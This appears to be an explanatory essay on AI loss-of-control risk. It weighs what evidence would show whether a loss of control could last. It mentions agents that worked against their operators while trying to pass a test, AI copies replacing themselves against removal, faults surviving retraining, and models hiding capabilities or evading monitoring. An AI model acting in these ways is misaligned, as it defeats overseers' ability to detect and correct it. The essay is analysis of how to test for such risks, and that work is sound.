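For AI systems in use today, those who doubt that a loss of control would last have the stronger argument. Their argument depends on people continuing to notice failures and correct them in time, so it is weaker where AI systems do much of the work of detecting failures.

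### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that the early arrival of AI that can do nearly all mental work would count as evidence against their view. Their argument would also be weaker if companies quickly gave AI systems authority over power grids or weapons despite known failures, because people would then be raising the stakes without first learning from their mistakes.

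Critics who blame instructions and poor containment should change their minds if agents in a well-secured system keep working against their operators after the task ends. The July agents don't meet that standard because most were trying to pass a test.

An agent that paid for its own computing for months without a sponsor would be more direct evidence against the sceptics. So would a population of AI copies that kept replacing its losses while people were removing it, or a fault that survived repeated, well-run attempts at retraining. A single break-in would not be such evidence, however much damage it did.

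A lasting loss of control would seem less plausible if capable agents kept losing money in longer trials, if their attempts to copy themselves kept failing against ordinary defences even as models improved, or if repeated shutdown drills got faster while companies relied more on AI.

The companies' policies include tests that could provide evidence against a danger. Anthropic would accept capability assessments showing that a model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, and OpenAI uses some evaluations to rule out a model having reached a new tier. These tests work as long as models can't hide their capabilities.

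Monitoring for evasion would stop working as a test at OpenAI's highest tier, which describes models capable of evasion that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out". A clean result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it has successfully concealed its behavior. Tests of the feedback loops depend less on a model's honesty, because people can check payments with a bank, count running copies from network traffic, and plant faults that the model doesn't know about.
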